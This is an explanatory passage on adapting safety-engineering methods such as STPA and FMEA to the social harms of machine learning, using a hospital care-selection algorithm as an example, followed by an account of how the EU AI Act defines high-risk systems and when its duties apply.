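### Safety engineering for social harms

If the two kinds of fault overlap this much, methods from one field might work in the other. Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues explored this in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), presented at a 2023 conference. They interviewed 30 industry practitioners about managing the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and found the existing processes disjointed and inconsistent. They then asked them for first reactions to two methods from safety engineering. STPA is Leveson's method of looking for unsafe commands. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each step of a process could go wrong and rate each one for severity, frequency and difficulty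 of detection.

Rismani and colleagues concluded that STPA and FMEA could both give social risk assessment a suitable structure, but they found serious obstacles to using them in an industry that works as fast as machine learning does. The interviews are evidence of what practitioners thought of the methods, but they can't show whether teams that adopt either one cause less harm.

Applying STPA to the hospital algorithm suggests how the method would transfer to social harm. The command is to select a patient for extra care, and failing to give that command is hazardous when the patient is seriously ill. Analysts then ask how that omission could happen. The algorithm relies largely on insurance claims for information about patients, and someone who can't get to a doctor generates few claims. Analysts can find the fault this way without comparing racial groups, though the reasoning is much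 easier to follow now that Obermeyer and colleagues have published their results.

FMEA's scoring would be harder to transfer. Engineers can usually agree that losing an engine is worse than losing a cabin light. Patients, doctors and insurers might rate the severity of a missed place in a care programme very differently, and averaging their ratings would hide the disagreement. STPA avoids this problem, but it finds unequal treatment only if somebody lists it as a loss to prevent.

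### How EU law draws the line

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the AI serves as a safety component in a product, such as a machine, lift or medical device, that existing product law requires an outside body to assess. The second is when the AI is put to a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, education, credit or policing, where the main concern is people's fundamental rights.

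The division is approximate. The list of sensitive uses also includes safety components in electricity supply and road traffic, where the obvious danger is physical. Driverless cars largely fall outside both routes because the Act leaves them to separate vehicle law. The Act's high-risk requirements must be taken into account when that law is written.

In a warehouse, AI that stops a robot before it hits someone could enter by the product route. AI that monitors and evaluates workers would enter through the list of uses, even if its main harm were physical, such as back injuries. The duties are much the same under both routes. The provider must manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights together, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies and some private users must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using many of the listed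 systems, but not those listed under electricity and traffic.

The EU AI Act's bans, including the ban on most uses of AI to infer workers' emotions, have applied since 2 February 2025. Under the 2024 text, the duties for high-risk systems were to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under both timetables, the duties for software that scores warehouse workers begin before those for warehouse robots.
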